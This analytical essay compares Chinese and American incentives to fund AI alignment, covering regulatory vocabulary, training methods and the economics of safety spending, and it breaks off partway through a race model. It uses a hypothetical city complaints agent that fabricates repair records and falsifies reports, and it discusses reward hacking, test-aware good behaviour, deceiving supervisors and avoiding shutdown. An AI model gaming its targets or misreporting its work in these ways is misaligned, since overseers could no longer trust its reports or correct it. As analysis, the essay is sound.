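# Whether China has more or less reason than its rivals to invest in AI alignment

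## What alignment means in China and in the West

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers began studying it because a capable system might pursue other goals, and the people responsible for it might notice too late or be unable to stop it. Companies in China and the United States now build most of the strongest general-purpose models, so much depends on how seriously each country takes that possibility.

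Writers who compare China and the United States disagree about which has the stronger reason to invest in alignment. Some say China does, because a state that depends on political control has reason to want obedient machines, while a private developer in a liberal democracy answers mainly to customers, investors and courts. Others reply that Chinese regulators want obedience in what a chatbot says about politics, which has little bearing on whether anyone could keep control of a powerful system. They add that authoritarian government and a race with the United States both make China more likely to neglect alignment. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke raises a similar doubt in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (September 2026). She writes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use the technology to tear society apart, and she cites an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister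 of state security, that put deepfakes and influence operations first and did not mention human extinction.

This dispute is partly about facts, but it also comes from officials, engineers and philosophers using the word "alignment" for different things, often without noticing.

The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. Their main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. The Commerce Ministry may acquire a role too. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites reports that the ministry has discussed export controls on AI models with several of these firms. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The United States has no single regulator of AI models comparable to the CAC, and some of the rules these companies must follow come from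 states such as California.

### How developers shape a language model

A language model produces text one piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Its developer first trains it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. At this stage the developer has not trained the model on what it should say, so it can continue almost any text, including text the developer would not want to publish. Nancy Yu points out in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (2024) that Chinese companies face a conflict, because varied training text makes a model more capable but some of it disparages the Communist Party.

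The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as questions paired with good answers. Next, the developer trains the model on feedback. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe in their survey *AI Alignment*. Human raters compare alternative answers from the model and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An AI system can do part of the raters' work. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles, and the developer uses the results for further training.

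Developers use similar training to teach refusal, showing the model harmful requests and rewarding it for declining. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI figures from 2023 in which refusal of harmful requests rose from almost nothing in the first large language models to more than 97 per cent. Finally, a developer can put filters around the model, separate programs that inspect the user's question and the model's answer and can block either.

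Yu's study from early 2024 describes how Chinese companies then combined the two approaches. They fine-tuned their chatbots towards "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve values, and added a keyword filter that made the user restart the conversation when a sensitive term came up. Yu put the same political questions to models on their Chinese platforms and on Hugging Face, an American site where developers post models that anyone can run. The Hugging Face version of Alibaba's model defended the right to mock political leaders, while the version on Alibaba's own platform answered that it depends on the type of government. The evidence is limited, since Yu tested four models with a handful of questions and individual models gave inconsistent answers, but it suggests that some of the political caution came from the filter rather than the model.

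Laukkonen and colleagues note that preference-based methods can technically be used with whatever value system the raters hold. A company that must make its chatbot follow a list of political values therefore has to acquire raters, data and tools that it could also use to make a system follow other instructions. This gives some support to the view that political control will help alignment.

But this kind of training has a weakness that adding raters does not fix, because it can only reward behaviour that somebody sees and approves of. Ji and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. In reward hacking, the score is an imperfect measure of what people want, and the system learns to exploit the gap. In goal misgeneralization, the score may be sound, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same score during training. Their example is the video game CoinRun, in which an agent that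 seemed to have learned to reach a coin had instead learned to reach the end of the level. When testers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. Likewise, a model that has learned to do what people want can look identical in training to one that has learned to win approval by any available means. The two behave differently later, in situations that training did not cover, and a filter for forbidden words does not address that problem.

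### Three aims under one name

Suppose a city government uses an AI agent to handle residents' complaints about water, noise and roads. An agent here means a model that can take actions, such as sending messages and editing records, as well as write text. The city sets it a target of closing 95% of complaints within ten days. The agent is courteous, and in a year it writes nothing a censor could object to. But it also finds that the fastest way to close a complaint is to record a repair that never took place, so the excellent results in its monthly reports are false.

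This agent is fully politically compliant, and a regulator who examined its language would find no violations. Political compliance means that a system's outputs stay within a state's political limits, whatever the system's goals. Every state sets some such limits, but China's go further than most, and generative AI services there must by law uphold core socialist values.

Intent alignment is a different aim. Korinek and Balwit quote the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The system has to meet this definition when it is highly capable, when nobody is watching and when it meets something new, since failures do most damage in those cases. If the city's officials wanted their pipes mended, the agent fails because it pursued the number and let the pipes leak.

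*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides the path from a person's wishes to a machine's actions into three steps, any of which can fail. The person has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and have the system translate it into the right actions. In one example, a man tells his phone late in the evening to "call Jon" and wakes his boss instead of his brother Jonathan. He knew what he wanted but conveyed it badly. The city made an earlier mistake as well, because it chose a target much narrower than its purpose. One could also blame the agent's execution. Korinek and Balwit concede that the steps can't be cleanly separated in practice.

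Their main distinction is between systems that are *directly* aligned, meaning their goals are consistent with those of their operator regardless of the effects on other people, and systems that are *socially* aligned, meaning their goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, including everyone they affect. Direct alignment is close to intent alignment, but also requires the system to carry out the task competently. They give the example of a developer who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and the system increases political polarisation. If this dismays the developer, direct alignment has failed. If he learns of it and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

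If the head of the city's complaints department never cared about the pipes and wanted good figures to show his superiors, the same agent is directly aligned with its operator. The residents still have no water, and the national government, which relies on figures from local officials, now has false ones. An agent that faithfully serves a local official may therefore be thoroughly misaligned with the state above him, so calling a system aligned is of little use without naming the person or body whose goals it serves.

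An honest agent can also do exactly what its operators want and still fail a political check. For example, it might give officials a word-for-word copy of residents' complaints that mention a forbidden subject.

Social alignment also raises the question of who speaks for society. Korinek and Balwit draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1950 that no general method can turn many individuals' preferences into one complete and consistent ranking without letting a single person dictate it. They therefore use a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it respects the choices on which a society broadly agrees. Larger groups agree on fewer choices, so a country may agree on fewer than a company's staff. Humanity as a whole agrees on few, but Korinek and Balwit include among them the basic forms of AI safety that would avoid human extinction.

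They also consider an operator who sincerely tries to act for everybody. If he is wrong about what society wants, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator", and they think the risk is significant wherever no democratic process can correct him. This applies to China, where the Party presents its list of values as the nation's own. If that claim were accurate, political compliance and social alignment would overlap a great deal, but Chinese citizens have few ways to dispute it. American companies face a milder version of the same problem, because their staff write principles for models used by people in many countries who never chose those staff.

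Loss of control here means that an AI system acts against the will of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct or stop it. It is most closely related to intent alignment. An inspector could expose the city's agent in an afternoon, and the officials could switch it off. A much more capable system with the same disposition might hide the evidence or obstruct the shutdown, and its clean record on political language would not prevent this.

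### The Chinese vocabulary

American and Chinese experts have had enough trouble with these terms to write glossaries for each other. The Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* came out of an unofficial dialogue that the Washington think tank has held since 2019 with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In February 2025, the two sides proposed twenty terms for AI risks and then exchanged their own definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

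*Anquan* (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security. It can refer to an accident, a cyberattack or a threat to Party rule, depending on the context. The English version of *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, uses "safety" in its title but "safety and security risks" in its text. The committee published a second version in September 2025, and an explanation of it by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reflects the word's broad meaning. According to China Daily, he wrote that the framework guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

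Because *anquan* can mean both safety and security, readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same document. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which its English version translates as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thought the pledge showed a strong similarity between Chinese and international thinking about catastrophic risks. Alex Colville disagrees in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which found that ten of the seventeen companies had contributed to a standard whose list of the main safety and security risks begins with violations of core socialist values. That is good evidence of what the regulator's content standard puts first, but it does not settle whether the same companies also worry about systems that escape control, since *anquan* can cover both concerns.

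The term *kekong* (可控), "controllable", is older than the current AI policy. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) traces the phrase "secure and controllable" to at least 2008, and describes banking rules of September 2014 that called for certain software and hardware to be based on Chinese intellectual property and a "controllable" supply chain. In those rules, the term referred to control over foreign suppliers. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) reports the same usage among officials at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, who wanted China to build "independent and controllable" networks.

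The older senses persist in AI policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* of July 2026, says that "control" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She was commenting on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and "always under human control", though the second phrase is harder to read as a preference for domestic technology.

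In the same speech, Xi used the term *shikong* (失控), or "loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes him on the need to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati knows of no earlier time he applied the term specifically to AI, but she finds it unclear whether he meant the alignment problem as the international research community understands it.

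In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang reports that Chinese writing has no established definition of *shikong* (loss of control) for AI, and he proposes one. On his definition, control is lost when a system fails to operate in accordance with the objectives that people intended, *or* when people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation. The city's agent, with its invented repairs, already meets the first condition, although the officials could stop it at any moment. On the narrower definition given above, it does not count as loss of control until they cannot. Li also records that the second version of the TC260 framework uses the word for losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might obtain that knowledge from a model. A Chinese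 statement about preventing *shikong* may therefore concern misuse by people. The English phrase has meanwhile entered Western rules, and Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds it in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

In Chinese documents, the meaning of *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), "value alignment", depends on what the writer hopes to prevent. In Yu's account, a Chinese company used alignment training to bring its chatbot into line with core socialist values so that the CAC would let it launch. The TC260 framework, as Li quotes it, lists value alignment alongside technical safeguards and collaborative governance among the principles that should keep AI from escaping human control.

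### How Chinese researchers use the word

The survey by Ji and colleagues is the fullest statement of how Chinese specialists understand alignment. Most of its authors work at Peking University, with others at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They say alignment aims to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values" and concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities.

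Ji and colleagues divide the aim of alignment into four principles. Robustness means that a system continues to behave as intended when conditions change or someone tries to trick it. Interpretability means that people can understand its reasoning. Controllability means that people can direct it and stop it if necessary, which is much more specific than *kekong* in a policy document. Ethicality means that it follows human moral norms. The first three would all help the city with its agent. For example, officials who could read the agent's reasoning might see that it had no information about any repair. The fourth is closer to social alignment and raises the same problem of deciding whose values to use. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a later survey that uses the four categories, notes that aligning a model with human values first requires determining which values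 those are and how to choose them. Ji and colleagues also treat "whom should AI align with?" as an open question. Their principles do not include political compliance, though an official could include it under ethicality by deciding which moral norms the system must follow.

The survey describes alignment work as a cycle. In forward alignment, developers train a system to meet a set of requirements. In backward alignment, they test the system, examine its internal workings and set rules for its use, then revise the requirements for the next round. The cycle is meant to catch dangers familiar from the American literature, including systems that seek power, deceive their supervisors or avoid being shut down. The survey argues that such behaviour can arise without a malicious user. At this level, there is no separate Chinese concept of alignment. However, the survey is written in English for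 an international field, so it shows what Chinese researchers mean by the word but not what a regulator in Beijing means by it.

Not all Chinese writers accept the concept. Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the research institute of the technology company Tencent, argued in 2026 that value alignment is a "pseudo-concept". Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he says that values have no stable definition because liberty, equality, security and other values cannot be reduced to a common measure. He also argues that humanity is not a single subject that AI could be aligned with, and that a few private companies on the American West Coast write down values on everyone's behalf, which he calls "ghostwriting". His third objection is that influence runs in both directions, since people who write and think alongside chatbots come to adopt the chatbots' standards. He calls the result "alignment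 theatre", a performance that calms the public without making AI safer. He would replace it with open deliberation, in which companies disclose who drafted a model's values and publish what they spend on alignment.

These objections are strongest against social alignment, where Korinek and Balwit had already conceded a good part of them. They hardly affect intent alignment. Even if Berlin is right that ultimate values are incommensurable, a city can still want true reports from its agent and fail to get them. Wang accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of ghostwriting but does not discuss the Party's list of twelve values, to which the charge would apply equally. The Party drew up that list for Chinese society as a whole, and AI services must now uphold it.

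Wang also sees alignment as a trade in which developers give up capability in return for reputation. His translator, Zilan Qian, finds his verdict on the field too harsh. She also doubts this argument and wonders whether it reflects a particularly Chinese concern. She notes that alignment takes staff, money and computing power that developers could use to make their models more capable, and that Chinese developers have less of all three than the American laboratories.

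## Why a controlling state might want aligned AI, and why it might not

Since alignment is costly, somebody has to want it enough to pay for it. Those who expect more of it from China believe that the Communist Party does want it and can make companies pay. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Party stays in power through institutions that do what it tells them, such as the army, the police, the courts and the censors.
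2. AI systems will do a growing share of the work of those institutions.
3. AI systems that do not do what the Party wants would therefore threaten its rule.
4. The Party can make developers bear the safety cost, which is the time, money or capability they give up to make a system safer.
5. So it will make them bear it, and China will invest more in alignment than its rivals.

Alignment here means intent alignment, or making AI do what the Party intends, whatever Chinese citizens or the rest of humanity may want. The argument is incomplete because a government that can force developers to invest in alignment may choose not to. A comparison with the United States must also consider what private developers do voluntarily.

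### Who has made the argument

The best-known version comes from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI. He met senior officials in China at the end of May 2023. In July he told two American congressmen, in a live audio discussion on Twitter, that he had warned those officials that a digital superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could take power from the Party. *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*, by Butts, reports that he thought the warning "resonated" because no government wants a machine to unseat it.

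This is weak evidence, because it is one man's impression of how his hosts took a remark. Musk also thought the Chinese government was acting on regulation because of the risk. The CAC published its first rules on generative AI the day after the discussion, but it had circulated a draft in April, before his visit. One of the congressmen, Mike Gallagher, answered that Chinese leaders would use AI as an instrument of totalitarian control, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country*. The two views are compatible, although Gallagher meant his as disagreement, because a government that wants total control through AI needs AI that obeys it.

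Thorbecke (2026) makes a more modest claim in her December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*. She describes Beijing as "notoriously obsessed with control" and concludes that officials have little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if that threatens the Party's hold on power, even though they publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. She gives this as a reason to take recent Chinese safety work seriously, though she thinks that work will probably not be enough. She does not claim that the Party's reason is stronger than that of American companies, which she thinks may be learning that they can't please investors with products too dangerous to deploy.

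The argument takes a darker form on internet forums about AI risk. One contributor wrote that the day humanity solves alignment is also the day the Chinese Communist Party gains unlimited intelligence and power, and that the Party's focus on power might lead it to be the one that invests seriously in the problem. This incentive alarms the writer because an AI that does exactly what a dictatorship wants would achieve intent alignment but could possibly be disastrous for everyone else.

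Others doubt that the incentive has had much effect so far. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is a discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether the Chinese Communist Party or the US government would make worse use of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. One participant suspects that Chinese safety research mostly aims to reduce false answers and prevent politically incorrect statements, with little thought for superintelligence. Another points to a May 2024 report showing that Chinese discussion of AI safety sometimes extends to human extinction.

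### Whether the Party needs obedient machines

Good historical evidence supports the claim that autocrats depend on the obedience of the people around them. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, the historian Yuval Noah Harari points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, observes that the domestic enemies of such regimes are often frustrated minorities within the ruling class. Liberal governments also need obedient armies and tax offices, but a president who loses an election usually leaves office and the state carries on, whereas the Party has no routine way of losing power.

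AI is less certain to take over the work of Chinese institutions in a way that calls for alignment. Censors already use machine learning to score social media posts for political sensitivity. These programs make mistakes, but they don't act or plan, so their loyalty is not a concern. Loyalty becomes an issue once AI agents draft orders, manage files or decide where to send the police, and how soon that happens is partly the Party's choice. A ruler who fears disobedient machines can keep people in those jobs, which requires no alignment research. Harari recommends something like this when he tells rulers like Putin and Maduro not to rush to embrace AI.

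The Party would struggle to enforce that limit everywhere. Provincial governments have their own reasons to adopt AI agents, such as saving money, and so do state banks and electricity companies. The Party might therefore come to depend on AI through thousands of small decisions that its leaders never made. A system that nobody can correct would be dangerous in any of these institutions.

The Party has reason to fear AI that is aligned with the wrong person, like the city agent that served a dishonest department head, as well as AI that is misaligned. An ambitious general could plot more safely with a perfectly obedient agent than with any colonel, because the agent would not inform on him. The Party could fund systems that obey the centre even against the wishes of the person using them, but building these is a hard technical problem. Or it could restrict who may use powerful systems at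 all, which is ordinary administration and something it has done with many other technologies.

### Cheap compliance

The Party can get most of the obedience it asks of chatbots without intent alignment. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, compares the stages at which a developer can control a model. Filtering the text a model first learns from has the deepest effect, because the model can't repeat what it wasn't trained on, but it takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Later training on preferences or written rules takes less of both. Its effects persist, though other people can train them away or find prompts that get around them. Hidden instructions and output filters take the least computing power and expertise and are the easiest to change, but they leave the model's knowledge and tendencies as they were.

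Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times reporters who watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal. They presume a filter triggered the refusal. If a filter is enough to satisfy the regulator, a company short of engineers will buy one. The company could then comply with every political rule for years without learning anything about whether its models would stay obedient when unsupervised.

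The best reply is that filters screen what an AI says and can't stop the actions the Party supposedly fears. A keyword list would never have caught the city's agent recording repairs that did not happen. Once agents do real work for the state, officials will discover that filtering no longer keeps the agents obedient, and they will have to invest in alignment. This is plausible, and probably the strongest point in favour of the whole argument. But it assumes that officials will notice the problem, which is difficult when a system falsifies its own results.

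### Loyal agents and competent ones

Rulers already face this problem with human subordinates. An able minister governs better than a mediocre one but is also more dangerous. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first formal model of this choice, in "Dictators and Their Viziers". In that model, a competent vizier is better at judging which plots are likely to succeed, and so at choosing when to betray the ruler. Weak rulers therefore appoint mediocre viziers. Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a follow-up model in which the subordinate can attempt a coup to become ruler himself.

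In Zakharov's formal model (*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, 2016), a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* formally models a spiral in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose. He then cares more about loyalty and less about competence, which makes a disastrous decision more likely.

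If rulers treat AI as they treat ministers, they may prefer weak systems they feel sure of to strong ones that need expensive alignment work, but a simple calculation shows why this need not follow. Let *V* be the extra value of a capable subordinate over a mediocre one, *p* the probability that the capable one betrays the ruler, *q* the probability that the mediocre one does, and *L* what the ruler loses if he falls. He should appoint the capable one when *V* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

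If *V* is 10, *p* is 4% and *q* is 1%, a ruler who would lose 100 by falling faces an extra expected loss of 3 from appointing the capable subordinate. That is less than *V*, so he should appoint him. A ruler who would lose 500 faces an extra expected loss of 15, so he should choose the mediocre one. If the capable subordinate is an AI system and alignment research cuts its probability of betrayal to 1.5%, the first ruler, who would have used it anyway, gains 2.5 from the lower risk. The second can now switch to the capable subordinate, and he gains 7.5. The numbers are invented, but they show how a ruler with more to lose can gain more from alignment, even though he is the one who distrusts capable subordinates.

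An AI system also differs from a minister in ways that help the ruler. It has no family to protect, and it can't expect a job under his successor unless someone steals a copy. Its developer can test it in thousands of staged situations where it could betray the ruler, which no dictator can do with his generals.

The same difficulty arises with the people who test the AI. A capable system might behave well only because it has recognised the test, and it takes very good engineers to distinguish this from loyalty. An insecure ruler distrusts subordinates that able. If he gives the job to loyalists instead, they may report a precise probability of betrayal, such as 1.5%, when nobody knows the real figure.

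### A ruler who is easier to capture

Harari argues that a dictator is vulnerable because a dictatorship is a centralised information network, in which information flows to one place and decisions come out of it. Whoever controls the person at the centre controls everything else, and autocrats tend to be paranoid and fairly easy to manipulate. In a democracy, courts, companies and voluntary associations make many decisions without asking the central government, so capturing a single office achieves less. In another conversation, Harari calls an algorithmic takeover of this kind far likelier than a robot rebellion. He says it could happen far more easily in an authoritarian regime, where the people at the top need only trust the algorithm enough.

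If Harari is right, an autocrat has more to fear from misaligned AI than a president does, and so a stronger motive to prevent it. But Harari also thinks that a centralised regime lacks the means to correct its mistakes, and he expects an AI at the centre of one to make terrible errors sooner or later. A frightened ruler might waste a lot of money on alignment without finding out. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant fears that censorship would keep the world from hearing about warning signs in Chinese AI projects. The state's record of concealing accidents gives this fear some support. Another participant replies that the leading laboratories publish little wherever they are.

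Harari's case rests on an analogy with emperors and sultans, but the Party is not much like a sultan's court. It has committees, inspectors and rival agencies, and it could compare advice from several AI systems built by different companies, much as autocrats have long had one security service watch another. This defence weakens as one man makes more of the decisions. A paranoid ruler may never trust an algorithm enough for it to take over, or he may come to trust it because he no longer trusts people.

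### Errors that come back as data

Another objection is that a controlling state may have poor information about the results of its own policies. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) compare governments to machine-learning systems, since both act, look at the results and adjust. Elections, newspapers and opposition parties give democratic governments much unwelcome information. Autocracies have to rely on petitions, secret polls and statistics, and their officials have strong reasons to falsify the statistics. Xi long presented his campaign against rural poverty as a victory for big data and AI, but he later acknowledged that some officials had moved people from rural homes into city apartments to improve the figures.

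Farrell and colleagues argue that machine learning will make this worse. A system trained on officials' false figures reproduces the falsehoods, and its output looks more objective than the officials did. The leader's ideology also influences what engineers optimise the system for and how everyone reads the results, so the results seem to him to confirm his prejudices. Citizens of a democracy can at least protest when an algorithm treats them badly.

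Farrell later described the essay's claims as matters of plausibility and pointed to a proper test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. Yang took ten million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and scored them with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. The model was poor at recognising politically sensitive speech, because people who have lived with censorship for decades avoid writing such things where a censor can see them. Training it on more Weibo posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users wrote more freely, improved its accuracy significantly.

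Even with good data, someone must set the score at which a prediction system prompts the police to act, as Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. If the score is too low, the police harass harmless people and cause a backlash, and if it is too high, they miss real opponents. In a city of a million people with a hundred organisers, a system that found ninety of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would also send the police to about 10,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that rulers respond by tightening control and then abruptly loosening it, citing China as an example.

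These are not failures of intent alignment. The sensitivity model does what its owners want as well as it can, and a system perfectly aligned with a ruler's intent would still mislead him if he had trained it on invented statistics. The objection matters here because reports of disobedient AI would pass through the same channels. An official who has bought an agent and reported excellent results will be reluctant to tell Beijing that the agent made them up. So a controlling state, which has the most need to know whether its systems are aligned, may have trouble finding out.

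A ruler whose officials lie to him has an unusually strong reason to want an honest AI system. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments already run opinion polls that only officials may read, because they want to know what the public thinks without letting the public find out. An honest AI system that reported only to the leadership would serve the same purpose. A commenter on Farrell's post thought he had exaggerated the danger. The Party has relied on informants and reports from local officials since it took power in 1949, and it has survived much bad information.

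### Training a model to say what is false

A controlling state's interest in alignment depends heavily on whether it can have an AI that is honest with its leaders and dishonest with its public. Suppose a model has read thousands of accounts of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and its developer then rewards it for saying that nothing happened. Patterns inside the model still represent the event as real, in the sense that it could use the information for other purposes. The model may learn to make an exception for this one topic, or it may learn to tell the people who grade it whatever they want to hear. In the second case, leaders could not trust its answers about whether the pipes had been mended, or whether it had done anything its operators would object to.

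Only tests of politically trained models can settle which of these happens. Ball and Hackemann describe an American case in which a small political change had large side effects. Musk wanted xAI's chatbot Grok to reflect his views, and changes to its hidden instructions included a direction to be more "politically incorrect". Grok then produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. The case is only indirect evidence, because the change was to Grok's instructions rather than its training, and it encouraged bluntness rather than falsehood. But it suggests that a developer who adjusts a model's politics may unintentionally change other behavior too.

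The Party's defenders can answer that censorship need not make a model dishonest. The CAC reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, and declining is not lying, so much of China's political control may never require a model to say anything false. Developers can also remove forbidden accounts of events from the training data, which leaves the model ignorant rather than dishonest. Companies everywhere train models to play characters and write fiction, apparently without making them unreliable for factual work. The state could even keep an uncensored model for its own officials. But if it used the same model for officials and the public, it would be relying on a system that lies convincingly to the public to tell the Party the truth, and the model's behavior with the public would not show how it behaves with officials.

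### Who pays, and for what

The Chinese state can almost certainly make companies spend money on how their models behave. Ball and Hackemann report that providers must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", as well as prompts the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. Providers have to pay for writing the questions, running the tests and retraining the models that fail.

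Regulation tends to direct money towards behaviour that inspectors can check. An inspector can read a system's answer to a political question and mark it right or wrong, but has no comparable way to establish whether a capable system would continue to obey when nobody was watching. A company that spends its safety budget on political questions has less left for anything else, so regulation could reduce work on intent alignment even if the Party cares about it.

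A state can get around some of this by regulating effort instead of results. It could require developers to spend a fixed share of their computing power on alignment research, or to let outside researchers examine their models before release. A company could still count its political testing as alignment research. Any government could adopt such rules, but one with close control over its companies should find them easier to enforce. Whether it would want to is less clear, because it also wants those companies to catch up with American ones, and time spent on safety would slow them down.

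### Why market developers might spend too little

The other half of the comparison is private companies. Economists expect a company to do too little about externalities, which are costs that its decisions impose on other people. Suppose that an AI accident would do $100 billion of damage, and that another year of testing, at a cost of $2 billion, would cut its probability from 5% to 2%. The testing would save society an expected $3 billion, which is more than it costs. But a company with assets of $20 billion would go bankrupt before it lost more than that, so testing would save it an expected $0.6 billion, too little for it to spend $2 billion on the testing.

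More generally, if a harm *H* occurs with probability *p* and a developer bears a share *k* of it, the developer will spend another dollar on safety only while that dollar reduces *k* × *p* × *H* by at least a dollar. A developer with a smaller share therefore stops sooner. Society would want it to keep spending as long as each dollar reduced *p* × *H* by at least a dollar.

Market developers still have a commercial reason to make their systems do what customers ask, since no city wants to buy an agent that makes up repairs. The theory predicts too little spending on harms that fall mainly on other people or that are too large for any company to pay for. Loss of control is a harm of both kinds. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which is with the customer, from social alignment, which is with everyone else. A market pays developers for direct alignment much more reliably than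 for social alignment.

States can make the same mistake by ignoring losses in other countries. If the $100 billion of damage were spread evenly over the world's population, about 17% would fall on China and about 4% on the United States. If each government counted only its own residents' losses, China's would value the testing at about $0.5 billion and the American one at about $0.1 billion, so neither would order it.

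The result changes when the accident is much larger. At $10 trillion, the testing would save China an expected $51 billion and the United States $12 billion, so both governments should insist on it. The company would go bankrupt after losing $20 billion, so it still values the testing at only $0.6 billion. A government's losses keep growing with the size of the accident, which is a sound reason to let governments decide how much safety is enough for the most dangerous systems. This favours China only if the American government leaves that decision to companies and the Chinese government does not. China would bear a larger share of any worldwide harm because its population is larger, but by the same calculation the American government also has ample reason to act.

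The calculation also assumes, too generously, that governments count their residents' losses in full. Voters can punish a government after a disaster, though they often forget or blame the wrong people. The Party does not face voters, so it may give ordinary harm to citizens less weight than an elected government would, but it would give enormous weight to anything that endangered its rule. Such a state would probably be strict about systems that could escape control at home and fairly relaxed about models that help criminals abroad. The United States has no better reason to protect foreigners, and Thorbecke is right that rogue AI is a cross-border problem.

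### What alignment research gives to censors

Once a laboratory publishes an alignment method, its competitors can use it without having paid for it, which gives every developer another reason to spend too little on alignment. So even if the Party very much wants obedient systems, it might let Anthropic and OpenAI pay for the research. This would work less well if American laboratories stopped publishing, or if their methods did not suit Chinese models.

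Ball and Hackemann worry about how a controlling state could use the alignment methods it gets for free. They call these methods dual-use, like nuclear physics, because a technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Written guidelines are especially convenient, since whoever holds the model can change its values by editing a document. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who can't see or challenge what was done. They apply this to companies as well as governments, and besides China they mention Vietnam, Russia and Iran, Musk's changes to Grok, and the Trump administration's pressure on American companies to alter their models.

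They do not want alignment research to stop, because they think powerful autonomous systems would be far more dangerous without it. They ask for more openness about how developers align their models, standard tests for censorship, and enough competing models that no single government or company decides what people can learn. They admit that nobody has worked out what to do when the state itself is the malicious actor.

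In all the cases they describe, alignment methods help with political control, but the argument for a Chinese advantage requires work on political control to help with alignment. Some of it probably does. An engineer who has learned to stop users from tricking a chatbot into insulting Xi knows something about stopping them from tricking it into helping with a weapon, because both tasks involve defending the model against people. He has learned much less about a system that has goals its developers never gave it and that nobody is tricking.

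## How a race changes the choice between safety and speed

So far, the ruler and the company have each weighed whether safety is worth it without considering a rival. A developer in a race also has to worry that its rival may get ahead while it tests its own system. Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They usually look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

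### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

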